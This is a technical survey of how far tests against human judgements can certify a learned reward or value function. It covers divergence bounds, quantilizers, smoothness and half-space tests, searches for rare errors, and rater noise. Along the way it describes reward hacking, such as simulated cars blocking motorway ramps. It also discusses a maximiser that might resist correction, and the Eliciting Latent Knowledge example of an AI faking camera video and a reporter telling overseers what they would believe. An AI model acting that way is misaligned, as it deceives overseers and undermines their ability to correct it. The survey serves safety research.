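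However, a trained network may not reach the exact solution, and some developers adjust the weight to keep the divergence near a target. They then know the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(p′/p) under p′. This is much weaker information than a limit on C, because an average of logarithms rises slowly when a few rare cases become far more likely. Moving all the probability into a region that had probability β under p takes a divergence of only ln(1/β). If β is 1 in 10,000, this is 9.2 nats (a nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural).

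Smaller shifts need less. The table also gives the chi-squared divergence χ², the average of (p′/p − 1)² under p.

| Share of p′ in an error region of mass 1 in 10,000 | Smallest KL divergence that allows it | Smallest χ² that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.14 nats | 8.9 |
| 10% | 0.60 nats | 100 |
| 50% | 3.9 nats | 2,500 |
| 100% | 9.2 nats | 10,000 |

Best-of-m has a KL divergence of at most ln m − (m − 1)/m, which is 4.7 nats for best-of-300. A developer who knew only that figure would have to allow for up to 58% of the answers being errors, although at most 3% are. To guarantee an error rate of at most 3% from the KL divergence alone, the developer would have to keep it below 0.14 nats, which would rule out even best-of-2.

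### The chi-squared bound and correlated proxies

The last column of the table comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the mean squares. Take p′/p − 1 as one quantity. For the other, subtract β from a variable that is 1 in the error region and 0 elsewhere, which has a mean square of β(1 − β). The error region's probability can then rise by at most √(χ²·β(1 − β)), so

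E_p′[|g − f|] ≤ α + β + √(βχ²).

With β at 1 in 10,000 and the same tolerance and gap as before, the chi-squared bound covers a χ² of up to 8.9. A quantilizer has a χ² of 1/q − 1, so under this bound it can select as narrowly as about the top 10%, whereas a limit on C allowed the top 0.33%. But the chi-squared bound still holds when the probability of some individual cases rises by far more than a factor of 300.

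Laidlaw and colleagues apply the same inequality to a different measure of agreement, the correlation ρ between g and f under the base policy. For each function, take its expected gain over the base policy and divide by its standard deviation there. Then

gain in f ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in g − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)].

The proof standardises f and g to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then subtracts ρ times f from g to leave the part of g that f does not explain. This part has a variance of 1 − ρ² under the base policy, so Cauchy–Schwarz limits how far optimisation can raise its average. Since the formula standardises both functions, the tester does not have to put them on a common scale. A developer can maximise the right-hand side during training. If it ends above zero, f has risen too, but there is no guarantee that training can bring it above zero.

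In the file-tidying example, ρ is 0.88. At k = 10, the theorem guarantees that people gain at least 0.094, and they actually gain 0.122. At k = 50, it guarantees only that they lose no more than 0.52, and they actually lose 0.48.

To apply the theorem over many steps, one has to compare how often each policy meets each combination of state and action. Laidlaw and colleagues call this the occupancy measure, and they estimate the divergence between two of them with an extra neural network. They then trained policies on imperfect rewards and measured the results with a reward they treated as true. (In the chatbot experiment the "true" reward came from a larger reward model, and action and occupancy penalties are equivalent there.)

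| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up far worse than the one it started from. In the traffic simulation, the proxy reward was average speed, and the self-driving cars blocked the ramps onto the motorway so that traffic already on it could move freely. The occupancy penalty made the largest difference in insulin dosing, where small changes to each dose add up. For the chatbot, its advantage over the KL penalty was smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty. The figures somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work,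 because each comes from the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which a developer relying on a proxy could not measure.

### Heavy-tailed errors and bounded ones

A KL penalty can fail in a different way when scores have no upper limit, as with raw reward-model scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the score as human value plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed, then for any average score, however high, some policy achieves it with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes.

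Suppose the score exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1, so that the average is 2. Scores above a million then occur once in a trillion cases. A policy that produces them once in 100,000 cases has an average score of about 22, but its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.00015 nats. With a threshold of a billion, the same gain requires a divergence about 700 times smaller. Because these policies are close to the base policy, they barely change human value, as long as human value has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues named their paper after this outcome. It is much milder than what a catastrophic function leads to, since people end up roughly where they started.

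The opposite result needs two assumptions. If the error has a light tail and is independent of human value, and human value has a light tail but no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises human value without limit. Independence is essential. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which human value follows a standard normal distribution and the score has errors only in cases with a value between −1 and 1. The highest scores then belong to those middling cases, so human value never gets beyond 1 however strict the selection. (They put the limit at 0, but stricter selection favours the best of the middling cases, so it is 1.)

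They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a chatbot had roughly a normal distribution, which has light tails. Random strings of tokens gave a less clear result for one of the models. A search for high-scoring inputs found none that would help a policy exploit the model with little KL divergence. Using the best one in 1% of answers would take 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They could not search all possible texts, of which there are more than 10^2000. They suspect that independence fails in practice, since optimising reward models has been known to reduce human value. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why training on imperfect reward models works.

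When g and f lie between 0 and 1, no error exceeds 1, and raising the probability of some region by 1 in 100,000 adds at most 0.00001 to the average score. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any function on this scale changes by at most √(KL/2), so a policy with almost no divergence can do almost no good or harm. But bounded errors become dangerous as the divergence grows, and at 9.2 nats every answer could be an error that a clean test of 30,000 cases missed.

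Developers could bound scores by clipping them, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can itself misrepresent what people want. A stock-trading program with clipped rewards, for example, is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. Where the developer applies the limit also matters. If individual scores are unbounded and only their average goes through a bounded function, the policy gains little from raising the average once it is near the upper bound. The policy can then do best by getting a few extreme scores while staying almost identical to the base policy, which leaves human value unchanged.

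### The case for quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to agents that maximise. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises her argument. The base distribution might be the actions that people would take, weighted by how likely they are to take them. An agent that maximises its winnings on the stock market may crash the market if that is profitable. People very rarely do this, so a quantilizer based on their behaviour would rarely do it either. On average, choosing from the top 10% of actions does at most 10 times as much harm as choosing from the whole base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much.

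Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with such a limit. Suppose the developer knows only that harm is never negative and that its average under the base distribution is small. In the worst case, all the harm lies in the action whose probability the agent has increased by the largest factor. So to keep expected harm within 1/q times the average, the agent must not multiply any action's probability by more than 1/q. Within that limit, it gets the highest expected g by multiplying the probabilities of the top-scoring actions by 1/q until they sum to 1, as a quantilizer does.

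*Explained simply quantilizers* suggests setting the fraction q according to how much risk one will accept. An agreement test helps in choosing a value for q, since the share of errors among a quantilizer's choices is at most β/q. If q is no larger than β, every choice could be an error.

Cross and colleagues recommend research on such designs. They expect a quantilizer to be easier to redirect when people discover a mistake in its values, whereas a maximiser might try to prevent the correction. According to MIRI's summary, an agent told only to do well enough could build a maximiser to do its work, but a quantilizer would seldom do so if that would be bizarre under its base distribution.

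The main drawback is lower performance. An excellent plan that people would think of one time in a million has at most a 0.03% chance of selection at C = 300, the same limit as an equally rare disaster. If scores follow roughly a normal distribution under the base distribution, the top 1 in 300 average 3.0 standard deviations above the mean and the top 1 in 30,000 average 4.2. Gaining those extra 1.2 standard deviations would take a hundred times as many judgements.

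Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, compared quantilizers with maximisers and with plain imitation of human players in three simulated games, each with a misleading reward. The quantilizers got better true scores than the maximisers in all three. They clearly beat imitation only in the game where the player controls a hopping robot, and only at the strictest fraction, 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where Taylor's guarantee applied. Carey's programs learned from a limited number of human games and only approximated the right distribution, so the real C may have differed from 1/q.

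A quantilizer also needs a base distribution that is already fairly safe. If 1% of ordinary actions are disastrous and g scores them highly, choosing from the top 1% could mean choosing a disaster every time. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect better from human demonstrators, who may forget to mention a possible failure but should not leave out mistakes they often make. Small average harm is not always enough, though. Carey shows that if g can understate some actions without limit, a rare and wonderful action can keep the demonstrators' average looking good even when everything the quantilizer chooses is bad. In such cases, either full optimisation or pure imitation has a better guarantee than quantilization. An agreement test avoids this problem because it counts both overstatements and understatements as errors, so they cannot cancel.

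Even a well-chosen limit on C works only as long as people keep to it. A competitor who selects harder will get higher scores and, at moderate selection pressure, probably better results, so the developer has a reason to do the same. Users can also exceed the limit by accident. A customer who asks a best-of-300 system for ten answers and keeps the one that g scores highest is selecting the best of 3,000, and the chance of an error can be ten times what the developer certified.

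## What smoothness, known structure and chosen questions add

A small worst-case error ε would protect people however hard anyone optimised, unlike a limit on selection pressure, because the loss is at most 2ε. But a sample can show that ε is small only if the tester also knows something about how f and g behave between the sampled cases.

### A limit on steepness

Cross and colleagues could make the spike in their catastrophic function as narrow as any test required, because a continuous function can be arbitrarily steep. Suppose instead that states are points in the d-dimensional unit cube, the test distribution is uniform, and the distance between two states is the largest difference in any one coordinate. Suppose also that the tester knows neither f nor g changes by more than L per unit of distance. The gap between f and g then changes by at most 2L per unit, since one may rise while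 the other falls.

1. Let x be the state where the gap is largest, so that the gap there is ε.
2. At a distance r from x, the gap is still at least ε − 2Lr. It therefore exceeds α at every state closer to x than r = (ε − α)/(2L).
3. These states fill a small cube centred on x, except where it sticks out of the world. At worst x is in a corner, and the part inside the world has side r and volume r^d.
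4. Every state in that part counts as a disagreement, so β is at least r^d.

Putting the value of r into the last step and rearranging gives, for any β below 1,

ε ≤ α + 2Lβ^(1/d).

The table uses L = 1. No smaller value is possible if f reaches both 0 and 1, because no two states are more than 1 apart.

| Dimensions d | 2Lβ^(1/d) when β is 1 in 10,000 | β that brings it to 0.1 | Clean random judgements needed | Judgements on an even grid |
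|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 60 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 1,200 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 6 in a million | 480,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 10^−13 | 31 trillion | 10 billion |
| 300 | 1.9 | 10^−390 | 10^391 | 10^300 |

With a tolerance of 0.02 and β of 1 in 10,000, maximising g loses at most 0.08 in two dimensions and 0.44 in four. In ten dimensions, the bound does not rule out losing everything. A test of 30,000 clean judgements is enough to reduce the second term to 0.1 in three dimensions, but not in four.

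The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Let f be a state's distance from one corner, and let g be the larger of f and c minus that distance, for some c. Both functions have a slope of at most 1. The gap between them is c at the corner and exceeds α only in a cube of side (c − α)/2. In ten dimensions, g can be 0.8 at the corner, where the true value is 0, and still have a β below 1 in 10,000.

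The last column shows what the tester gains by choosing the cases. With ten evenly spaced values per coordinate, every state is within 0.05 of a tested one, so agreement on every tested state limits the gap to α + 0.1 everywhere. This conclusion is certain, whereas the random test has a 5% chance of accepting a g it should reject. It also holds if the developer chose g after seeing the cases, provided g respects the slope limit. But ten coordinates require ten billion judgements, which at ten seconds each would take one person about 14,000 years of full-time work. No other arrangement needs fewer cases, because any set of fewer than 10^d leaves some state more than 0.05 from the nearest case.

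### When one switch separates safety from a crash

All of this depends on L, which can be large because human value can change suddenly. At the railway junction, when train 2 is already turning, moving the other switch lowers the value from 0.7 to 0. Suppose a switch's position is a coordinate from 0 to 1, and only the last hundredth of its travel diverts the train. Human value then falls by 0.7 over a distance of 0.01, so L is at least 70. Even in two dimensions, bringing the second term down to 0.1 would require 5.9 million clean judgements instead of 1,200.

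Small physical changes can often make a large difference to value. A car that stops a metre later may hit a pedestrian, and a slightly higher dose of a drug may kill. The same is true of small changes to text, since adding the word "not" can turn good medical advice into dangerous advice.

If the tester knows where the jump is, they can treat collisions and safe states as two separate sets and sample each. The functions then have to be smooth only within each set. The tester could also describe states by what people care about, such as the number of people hurt and the minutes of delay, since f probably changes gradually with those. But the bound then applies only if g also depends on nothing else, so that two states with the same injuries and delays get the same score however different they are physically. A neural network that reads raw text or camera images is not guaranteed to do this,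 and its developer may not know every jump in human value.

### Half-space tests for weighted sums

If value is a weighted sum of known features, the tester needs far fewer judgements. Each exact judgement gives one linear equation for the weights, so with 4,000 features, 4,000 well-chosen judgements determine f in every state. The tester could then compute ε without any more judgements.

Brown and colleagues need less than that, because they ask only whether a robot that behaves optimally for its own reward also behaves optimally for the human's, and don't try to find the weights. Their aligned reward set contains every reward function for which this is true, including many that differ greatly from the human's.

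To test whether a robot's reward belongs to the set, the tester starts from a state and considers each possible action. For each one, the tester adds up the features the robot can expect to meet if it takes that action and then behaves as people would want, with later steps counting less. The action's value is this total multiplied by the reward weights. Let a be an action that is best by the human weights, and b one that is not. The robot passes if

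w′ · (total for a − total for b) > 0

for every such pair in every state, where w′ stands for the robot's weights. Each inequality confines w′ to one side of a plane through the origin, which mathematicians call a half-space.

In the restaurant example, people give satisfaction twice the weight of meals. If g is a weighted sum that rises with both, we can test it with a single question: does it rate one unit of satisfaction above one unit of meals? The learned function fails this test because it has the weights reversed.

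A robot that satisfies all the inequalities is aligned, because its own weights rank every action that people consider best above every action that they don't. So the human's best behaviour is also best for the robot, and no behaviour that is best for the robot includes an action that people consider inferior. The inequalities have to be strict, because otherwise a robot with a reward of zero everywhere would pass.

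The test can still reject an aligned robot. If people are indifferent between two excellent actions, and the robot ranks one of them first and the other last, it will always choose an excellent action but still fail the test.

The number of questions depends on what the tester may ask for.

| The tester can ask for | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| The robot's weights | 1 |
| Rewards of single states | At most one per feature |
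| Values of states and actions | At most one per feature, times one more than the number of states an action can lead to |
| Preferences between courses of action | Few, since random questions shrink the set of possible weights exponentially |
| Actions only | No finite number is enough |

Many inequalities follow from others, so a computer can remove the redundant ones. In one of the simulated worlds, a robot crosses an island to reach a goal with a reward of 50. Each step on land has a reward of -1 and each step in water has a reward of -50. Two questions are enough to verify any rational robot there: whether it would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and whether it prefers land to water.

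Brown and colleagues tested the method in random grid worlds. Testers who could ask for a robot's weights or preferences classified every robot correctly. When the tester could only watch actions, the best method was nearly perfect but occasionally accepted a misaligned robot. A simpler method, which checks only the states where the choice of action matters most, needed more questions as the grid grew, even though the rewards were no more complex.

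They also used a driving simulator to try the harder case, in which the human cannot write down the reward. A program stood in for the human and answered up to 100 questions, from which the method built a test. The test had to predict whether a reward function would agree with the simulated human on a pool of more than 1,000 questions. The best tests were 100% accurate, and one of these had only six questions. In a pilot study where the researchers supplied their own preferences instead of using a program, accuracy peaked at 72%. They had aimed for equal numbers of aligned and misaligned robots, so guessing would score about 50%. They also decided which rewards were aligned by judging whether one trajectory for each seemed reasonable, a procedure they call unjustified.

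### Guarantees that cover many environments

A robot that passes in one environment may fail in another. Brown and colleagues prove a version of the 2ε bound for agents that act over many steps. If the robot's reward is within ε of the human reward in every state, a rational robot loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in total reward in any environment, where γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total can be as high as 1/(1 − γ), so the loss is again at most a fraction 2ε of that maximum.

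They then show how to establish such a small gap with two test environments, without assuming linear values. In every state except the best and the worst, the robot can either stay or take a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst. Suppose people value a state at 0.6 and the tester accepts an error of 0.05. In the first environment, the gamble has a 55% chance of success and the robot should stay. In the second, it has a 65% chance and the robot should gamble. A robot that does both must value the state between 0.55 and 0.65.

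This test takes more work than the phrase "two queries" suggests, because each query asks for the robot's choice in every state. On the 20-switch railway, the two queries require about 2.1 million choices, and the tester must know f for every setting to set the odds. The proof also rescales the robot's rewards to run from 0 to 1, so it doesn't cover a robot that is indifferent between all states. Such a robot could give all the right answers by luck.

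The linear test requires a rational robot that uses the same features as the human. Brown and colleagues point out that these features can be very complex and can come from a neural network. A typical reward model has this form, because its last layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers that the earlier layers produce. But for the test to apply, f must also be a weighted sum of those numbers. If the earlier layers produce identical features for a safe answer and a dangerous one, no choice of weights can give the two answers different values.

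### Searching where g is high

Most judgements in a random sample are of ordinary cases that an optimiser would never choose. Computers can score cases much faster than people can judge them, so the tester can use g to choose which cases people see.

Suppose people judge 30,000 of a chatbot's answers, chosen at random, and never disagree with the learned value function. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top-scoring 1 in 300 answers could still choose an error 3% of the time. Suppose the tester instead scores 9 million answers and has people judge the 30,000 with the highest scores. If they again find no disagreement, the tester can be 95% confident that the quantilizer chooses an error at most 1 time in 10,000, a guarantee 300 times as strong from the same number of judgements.

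The better guarantee covers fewer optimisers. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1 in 30,000 relies on only 300 of the judged answers, so its error rate could be as high as 1%, though the random test would guarantee nothing at that pressure. A developer who changes the chatbot also has to start again, since the new one may write answers that the old one never would.

A tester can also search for errors by changing an input step by step until g is high and human judgement is low. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) counts such an attack as successful if g scores one answer higher and a "gold" reward, which stands for human values, scores the other higher. This can happen by chance when the two answers are similar, so the paper adds a stricter standard for experiments with a simulated gold reward. The answer must score above average on g and more than 1.96 standard deviations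 below average on the gold reward. The paper describes this gold-reward cutoff as the bottom 5% of answers, but for a normal distribution it is the bottom 2.5%. With real models, a language model or human raters replace the gold reward. If a language model is used, the search finds disagreements between g and that model.

The errors a search can find depend on the route it takes. In the example of the city's electricity supply, the blackout spike covers 0.3% of the range, and the scores beside it are flat. A search that climbs towards higher scores reaches the spike only if it starts inside it. A thousand climbs from random starting points therefore all miss the spike 5% of the time, as often as a thousand random cases do. Climbing helps if g slopes up towards the error from further away.

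Other searches use people's ideas about what might go wrong. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) includes a template for one that gives a language model two answers, the reward model's scores for them, and an attribute that might explain why the first scored higher. The language model then rewrites the second answer to make it better than the first on that attribute, changing nothing else. If the first answer still scores higher, the search has probably found an error. The search can find only errors related to attributes that someone thought to list.

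If a search would find a certain kind of error 95% of the time, finding none is good evidence that g has no error of that kind, but it is no evidence about other kinds. A developer can estimate this rate by planting errors in copies of g and counting how many the search finds, but the planted errors may be easier to find than the real ones.

### Estimating rare outputs from inside the network

Some experiments allow a direct check on failed searches because the researchers knew how often the thing they were looking for occurred. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often a small language model, given random strings, would pick a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as its next output. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion strings of each type through each of three models to get the true frequencies,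 and chose tokens that came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. They then allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs, usually too few for random sampling to produce the token even once.

Importance sampling methods search for inputs that produce the token and sample mostly from inputs like them. They then correct for this oversampling. If the new distribution makes an input 1,000 times more likely, each hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. These methods did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and strings and found that for the rarest tokens the search often found no suitable input, so the estimate was zero even though the token did occur.

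Finding only some of the bad inputs can be just as misleading. Suppose an error region has two parts, with probabilities of 1 and 9 in a million. The search finds the first part and draws from it once in every 1,000 draws, but draws from the second only once in a billion. After 30,000 draws, the estimate will almost always be near 1 in a million, a tenth of the true value. If a draw lands in the second part, it counts as 9,000 hits and the estimate jumps to about 30%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which alters a model's weights to make the rare output more common, calls this problem under-coverage.

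Even so, importance sampling can save a great deal of sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a language model would give a harmful answer to a particular request. They drew answers from a copy of the model whose internal activity they had steered towards harmful behaviour. With 1,000 answers per request, their estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling, and the advantage over ordinary sampling was larger for rarer behaviour. The estimates cover only the requests they tried, so they would not reflect a dangerous request that nobody included.

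A second family of methods uses activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its output, and doesn't need to find a bad input. Wu and Hilton split each activation into a part that favours the chosen token and a remainder, then combined every first part with every remainder. 65,536 activations yield about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to estimate a frequency of one in a billion. The method assumes that the two parts are independent. Parulekar and Liu found that it overestimates frequencies, especially for the rarest tokens.

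Their own method works in stages. To estimate a probability of one in a billion, it could use nine successive thresholds, with one in ten of the remaining activations exceeding each. At each threshold, it discards the activations below, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average, but their errors varied more from token to token. Across the methods, the spread of these errors ranged from a factor of about 4 to more than 1,000. For a safety test, the method that overestimates may be better, since an underestimate can hide a danger.

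Neither approach produces an upper bound that a certificate could use. Parulekar and Liu state that theirs is "not a formal safety-certification method". Their method draws activations from a distribution that is fitted to the data and may be wrong in the tails, and some of those activations may not correspond to any possible text. Their evidence comes only from networks of one to four layers.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. They start from a normal distribution of inputs and calculate an approximate distribution of the activations layer by layer, tracking averages, correlations and higher-order terms. They prove that for wide networks this can match the accuracy of sampling while reducing computation by a factor equal to the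 network's width. In tests with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the gain was sometimes more than a hundredfold, and the advantage in estimating rare events grew as the events became rarer. But the proof covers networks with random weights and limits only the average error over those weights. The error could still be large for unusual weights, and training could produce such weights.

These methods are also harder to apply to an agreement test. They all estimate how often a network does something a program can recognise, such as choosing a token, but finding disagreement with f requires a person to judge each case. Importance sampling could still work if people judged the cases it draws. The methods that recombine activations would need either a formula for f or a second model to stand in for f, and with a second model they would measure agreement with that model instead of f.

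Some errors can be found without asking people for more judgements. If people rate no railway setting above 0.9, any score from g above 0.9 + α is an error. A computer could find the collision this way by scoring all 1,048,576 settings. If g scored the collision at exactly 0.9, this check would miss it, but the collision would only tie with the best setting.

The developer can also use the weights to calculate a strict limit on how steep g is. In a simple network, this limit is the product of the most that each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If each of ten layers can at most double the distance, the slope of g is at most 1,024. The true slope is usually much lower, but the limit holds for every input, including those that nobody sampled. The smoothness bound also requires a limit on the slope of f, which nobody can calculate from the weights of g.

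## Whether human judgements are the right standard

The bounds so far assume that people's answers match f. A real test compares g with those answers, which can be wrong. Passing the test therefore limits only the gap between g and the answers, and a certificate about f also needs a limit on the gap between the answers and f. Random mistakes mainly mean the test needs more judgements. Mistakes that people share are worse, because collecting more judgements doesn't reveal them.

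### The cost of random mistakes

Suppose people choose between two answers and pick the wrong one at a rate ν, independently from case to case and regardless of whether g is right. A label then disagrees with g if g is wrong and the label right, which has probability β(1 − ν), or if g is right and the label wrong, which has probability (1 − β)ν. Adding these gives

measured disagreement = ν + β(1 − 2ν).

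If 25% of the human judgements are wrong (ν = 25%), a perfect g disagrees with 25% of them, and a g that is wrong on 1 pair in 10,000 disagrees with 25.005%. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence takes about 200 million judgements. If the judgements had no errors, 30,000 would be enough.

| Share of labels that are wrong (ν) | Judgements needed to show β below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
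| 1% | 2.8 million |
| 5% | 16 million |
| 10% | 38 million |
| 25% | 203 million |
| 40% | 1.6 billion |

*Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, describes a team of 29 professional raters who each complete about 40 three-way comparisons a day. If each comparison counts as one judgement, the team would need 26 working days to make 30,000 judgements and about 700 years to make 200 million.

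Even then the tester must know ν exactly, because the tester estimates β by subtracting ν from the measured disagreement and dividing the result by 1 − 2ν. If the tester believes ν is 25% when it is 24.9%, the estimate is too low by 20 in 10,000, which is twenty times the β in question.

Training tolerates label noise better than certification does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, describes a training method that also divides by 1 − 2ν and fails only when ν reaches 50%, where the labels are pure noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 training labels were wrong, yet the results followed the same kind of curve as with clean labels, though the fit was slightly looser. Training only has to pick up the pattern that the labels share, while a tester who wants to certify that errors are rare has to know the amount of noise precisely.

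### How often raters agree

Nobody can observe ν directly, but how often raters agree is evidence about it. Two raters who err independently at rate ν agree with probability (1 − ν)² + ν², so an agreement rate of 62.5% corresponds to a ν of 25%.

Agreement in recent preference datasets falls on both sides of that figure. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 samples. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) collected people's choices between AI agents' responses that handle private information, and *AttuneBench* (2026) did the same for emotional conversations. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), at least three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. People also disagree with their own earlier judgements. When ten participants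 in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) judged pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, they made the same choice in 51 of 75 comparisons.

| Raters | Agreement | Rough ν if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| *TaP* | nearly 80% | 11% |
| *PrivacyAlign* | 78.1% | 13% |
| Lv and colleagues | 71.4% | 17% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, same person twice | 68.0% | 20% |
| *AttuneBench* | 57.6% | 31% |

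These rates affect how to interpret a reward model's accuracy. LM Arena's model disagreed with people on about 26% of everyday pairs. If people pick the wrong answer on 13% of such pairs, the model is wrong on about 17%. If people are wrong on 26%, a perfect model could get the same score.

If experts' errors are independent, a model can agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other, so agreement between experts is not the practical ceiling that Lv and colleagues take it to be. At an expert error rate ν of 17%, a perfect g would agree with a single expert 83% of the time, whereas two experts agree 71% of the time. A model that agreed with experts 71% of the time would be wrong on 17% of pairs.

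### What repeated labelling repairs

Taking the majority judgement of several people on each case quickly reduces independent errors. If each rater is wrong 25% of the time (ν = 25%), the majority is wrong 16% of the time with three raters, 3.4% with 11, and about once in 100,000 cases with 63. Having 63 people judge each of 30,000 cases takes 1.9 million judgements instead of 200 million, and the tester no longer needs an exact value for ν.

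The tester needs fewer judgements if they collect one per case and call in 63 more raters only where that judgement disagrees with g. The tester will miss an error in g if the first rater makes the same mistake, which a quarter of them do, so the test needs 40,000 cases instead of 30,000. The total still falls to about 670,000 judgements.

An agreement rate alone doesn't show whether adding raters will make the labels more accurate. A rate of 71.4% fits experts who each err at random on 17% of all pairs, but it also fits experts who agree on the 43% of pairs with an obvious winner and choose at random on the rest. Taking the majority of three leaves 8% of the labels wrong in the first case and 29% in the second, where no number of extra raters helps. Lv and colleagues found all their experts unanimous on 57.8% of pairs, but this figure doesn't distinguish the two cases. It is close to the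 57.1% that a pairwise rate of 71.4% always implies with exactly three raters and two options, whatever causes the disagreements.

The truth probably lies in between, with error rates that vary from case to case. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. They used a program to look for suspicious labels in five common datasets, and it flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the comparisons. A flagged label is not necessarily wrong. A tester who needs to know ν to within 0.005 percentage points cannot get it from figures like these.

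One response is to keep only the clear cases. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its reward model only on strong preferences, 291 pairs out of 821 judgements, because people repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences but only 58.6% of their slight ones. This makes the labels more reliable, but a certificate based on them would cover only pairs with a clear winner. An optimiser that compares many good answers may mostly face pairs without one.

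Some disagreement reflects different preferences rather than error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five people judged each pair of answers. On 24% of the pairs, they preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. If those people want different things, their labels aren't noisy measurements of a single f, and the developer has to decide whose values f should represent before a test of g is meaningful.

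### Mistakes that people share

Majority voting works only on cases where each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. If a common misconception leads 60% of people to the wrong answer, the majority of 63 raters will be wrong about 95% of the time.

Call the answer that a very large group of raters would give the settled judgement. Suppose it is within α of f except on a share s of cases, and let β now be the rate at which g differs from the settled judgement by more than α. Then g is within 2α of f except on a share of at most β + s. For an optimiser with selection pressure C, the average gap is at most

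2α + C(β + s).

With 30,000 clean settled judgements and a C of 300, the term Cβ is at most 0.03. If people share a mistake on 1 case in 1,000, s is 0.001 and Cs adds another 0.3. To keep Cs to 0.03, s would have to be at most 1 in 10,000, and the agreement test provides no evidence about s.

The test favours functions that copy human mistakes. If s is 1 in 1,000, f would disagree with about 30 of the 30,000 settled judgements and fail, while a g that reproduced every human mistake would pass. Optimising that g would then lead to cases that people overrate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts the same problem when AI agents do safety research, because the mistakes that remain after optimisation are mainly those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

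Using language models as judges can make shared mistakes harder to notice. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which was more often than people did. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) cautions against treating this agreement as accuracy, because such judges share training data and model families, so their errors are correlated. Classical methods of combining verdicts assume that errors are independent given the true answer. The correction for families of similar prompts also applies to panels of judges. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of 0.3, nine judges count as 2.6 independent ones, and a panel of any size counts as at most 3.3.

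### Predicting the judge or reporting the truth

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which human judges go wrong because they can't see enough. An AI system called SmartVault guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries out a given plan, and people watch the predicted video and say whether the outcome is good. A plan too complicated for people to follow might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the video looks fine.

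To predict a faked video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering. Developers could therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. They would train it on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones. Christiano and his co-authors compare two reporters that training might produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into an answer. The human simulator gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the video.

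| What happens | What the judge says | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | There | There | There |
| A robber visibly takes it | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A robber takes it and fakes the video | There | Gone | There |

If the test contains only cases like the first two, both reporters pass with no disagreements. Adding cases like the third makes the test worse if the judge supplies the labels, because the direct translator's correct answers are then marked wrong. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about training, where any human mistake favours the simulator.

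A tester could stage hidden thefts and would then know the truth about them. This would expose a reporter that simulates a judge who sees only the video. But a reporter that simulates someone as well informed as the tester would pass, and would still be wrong about a theft that no person could detect.

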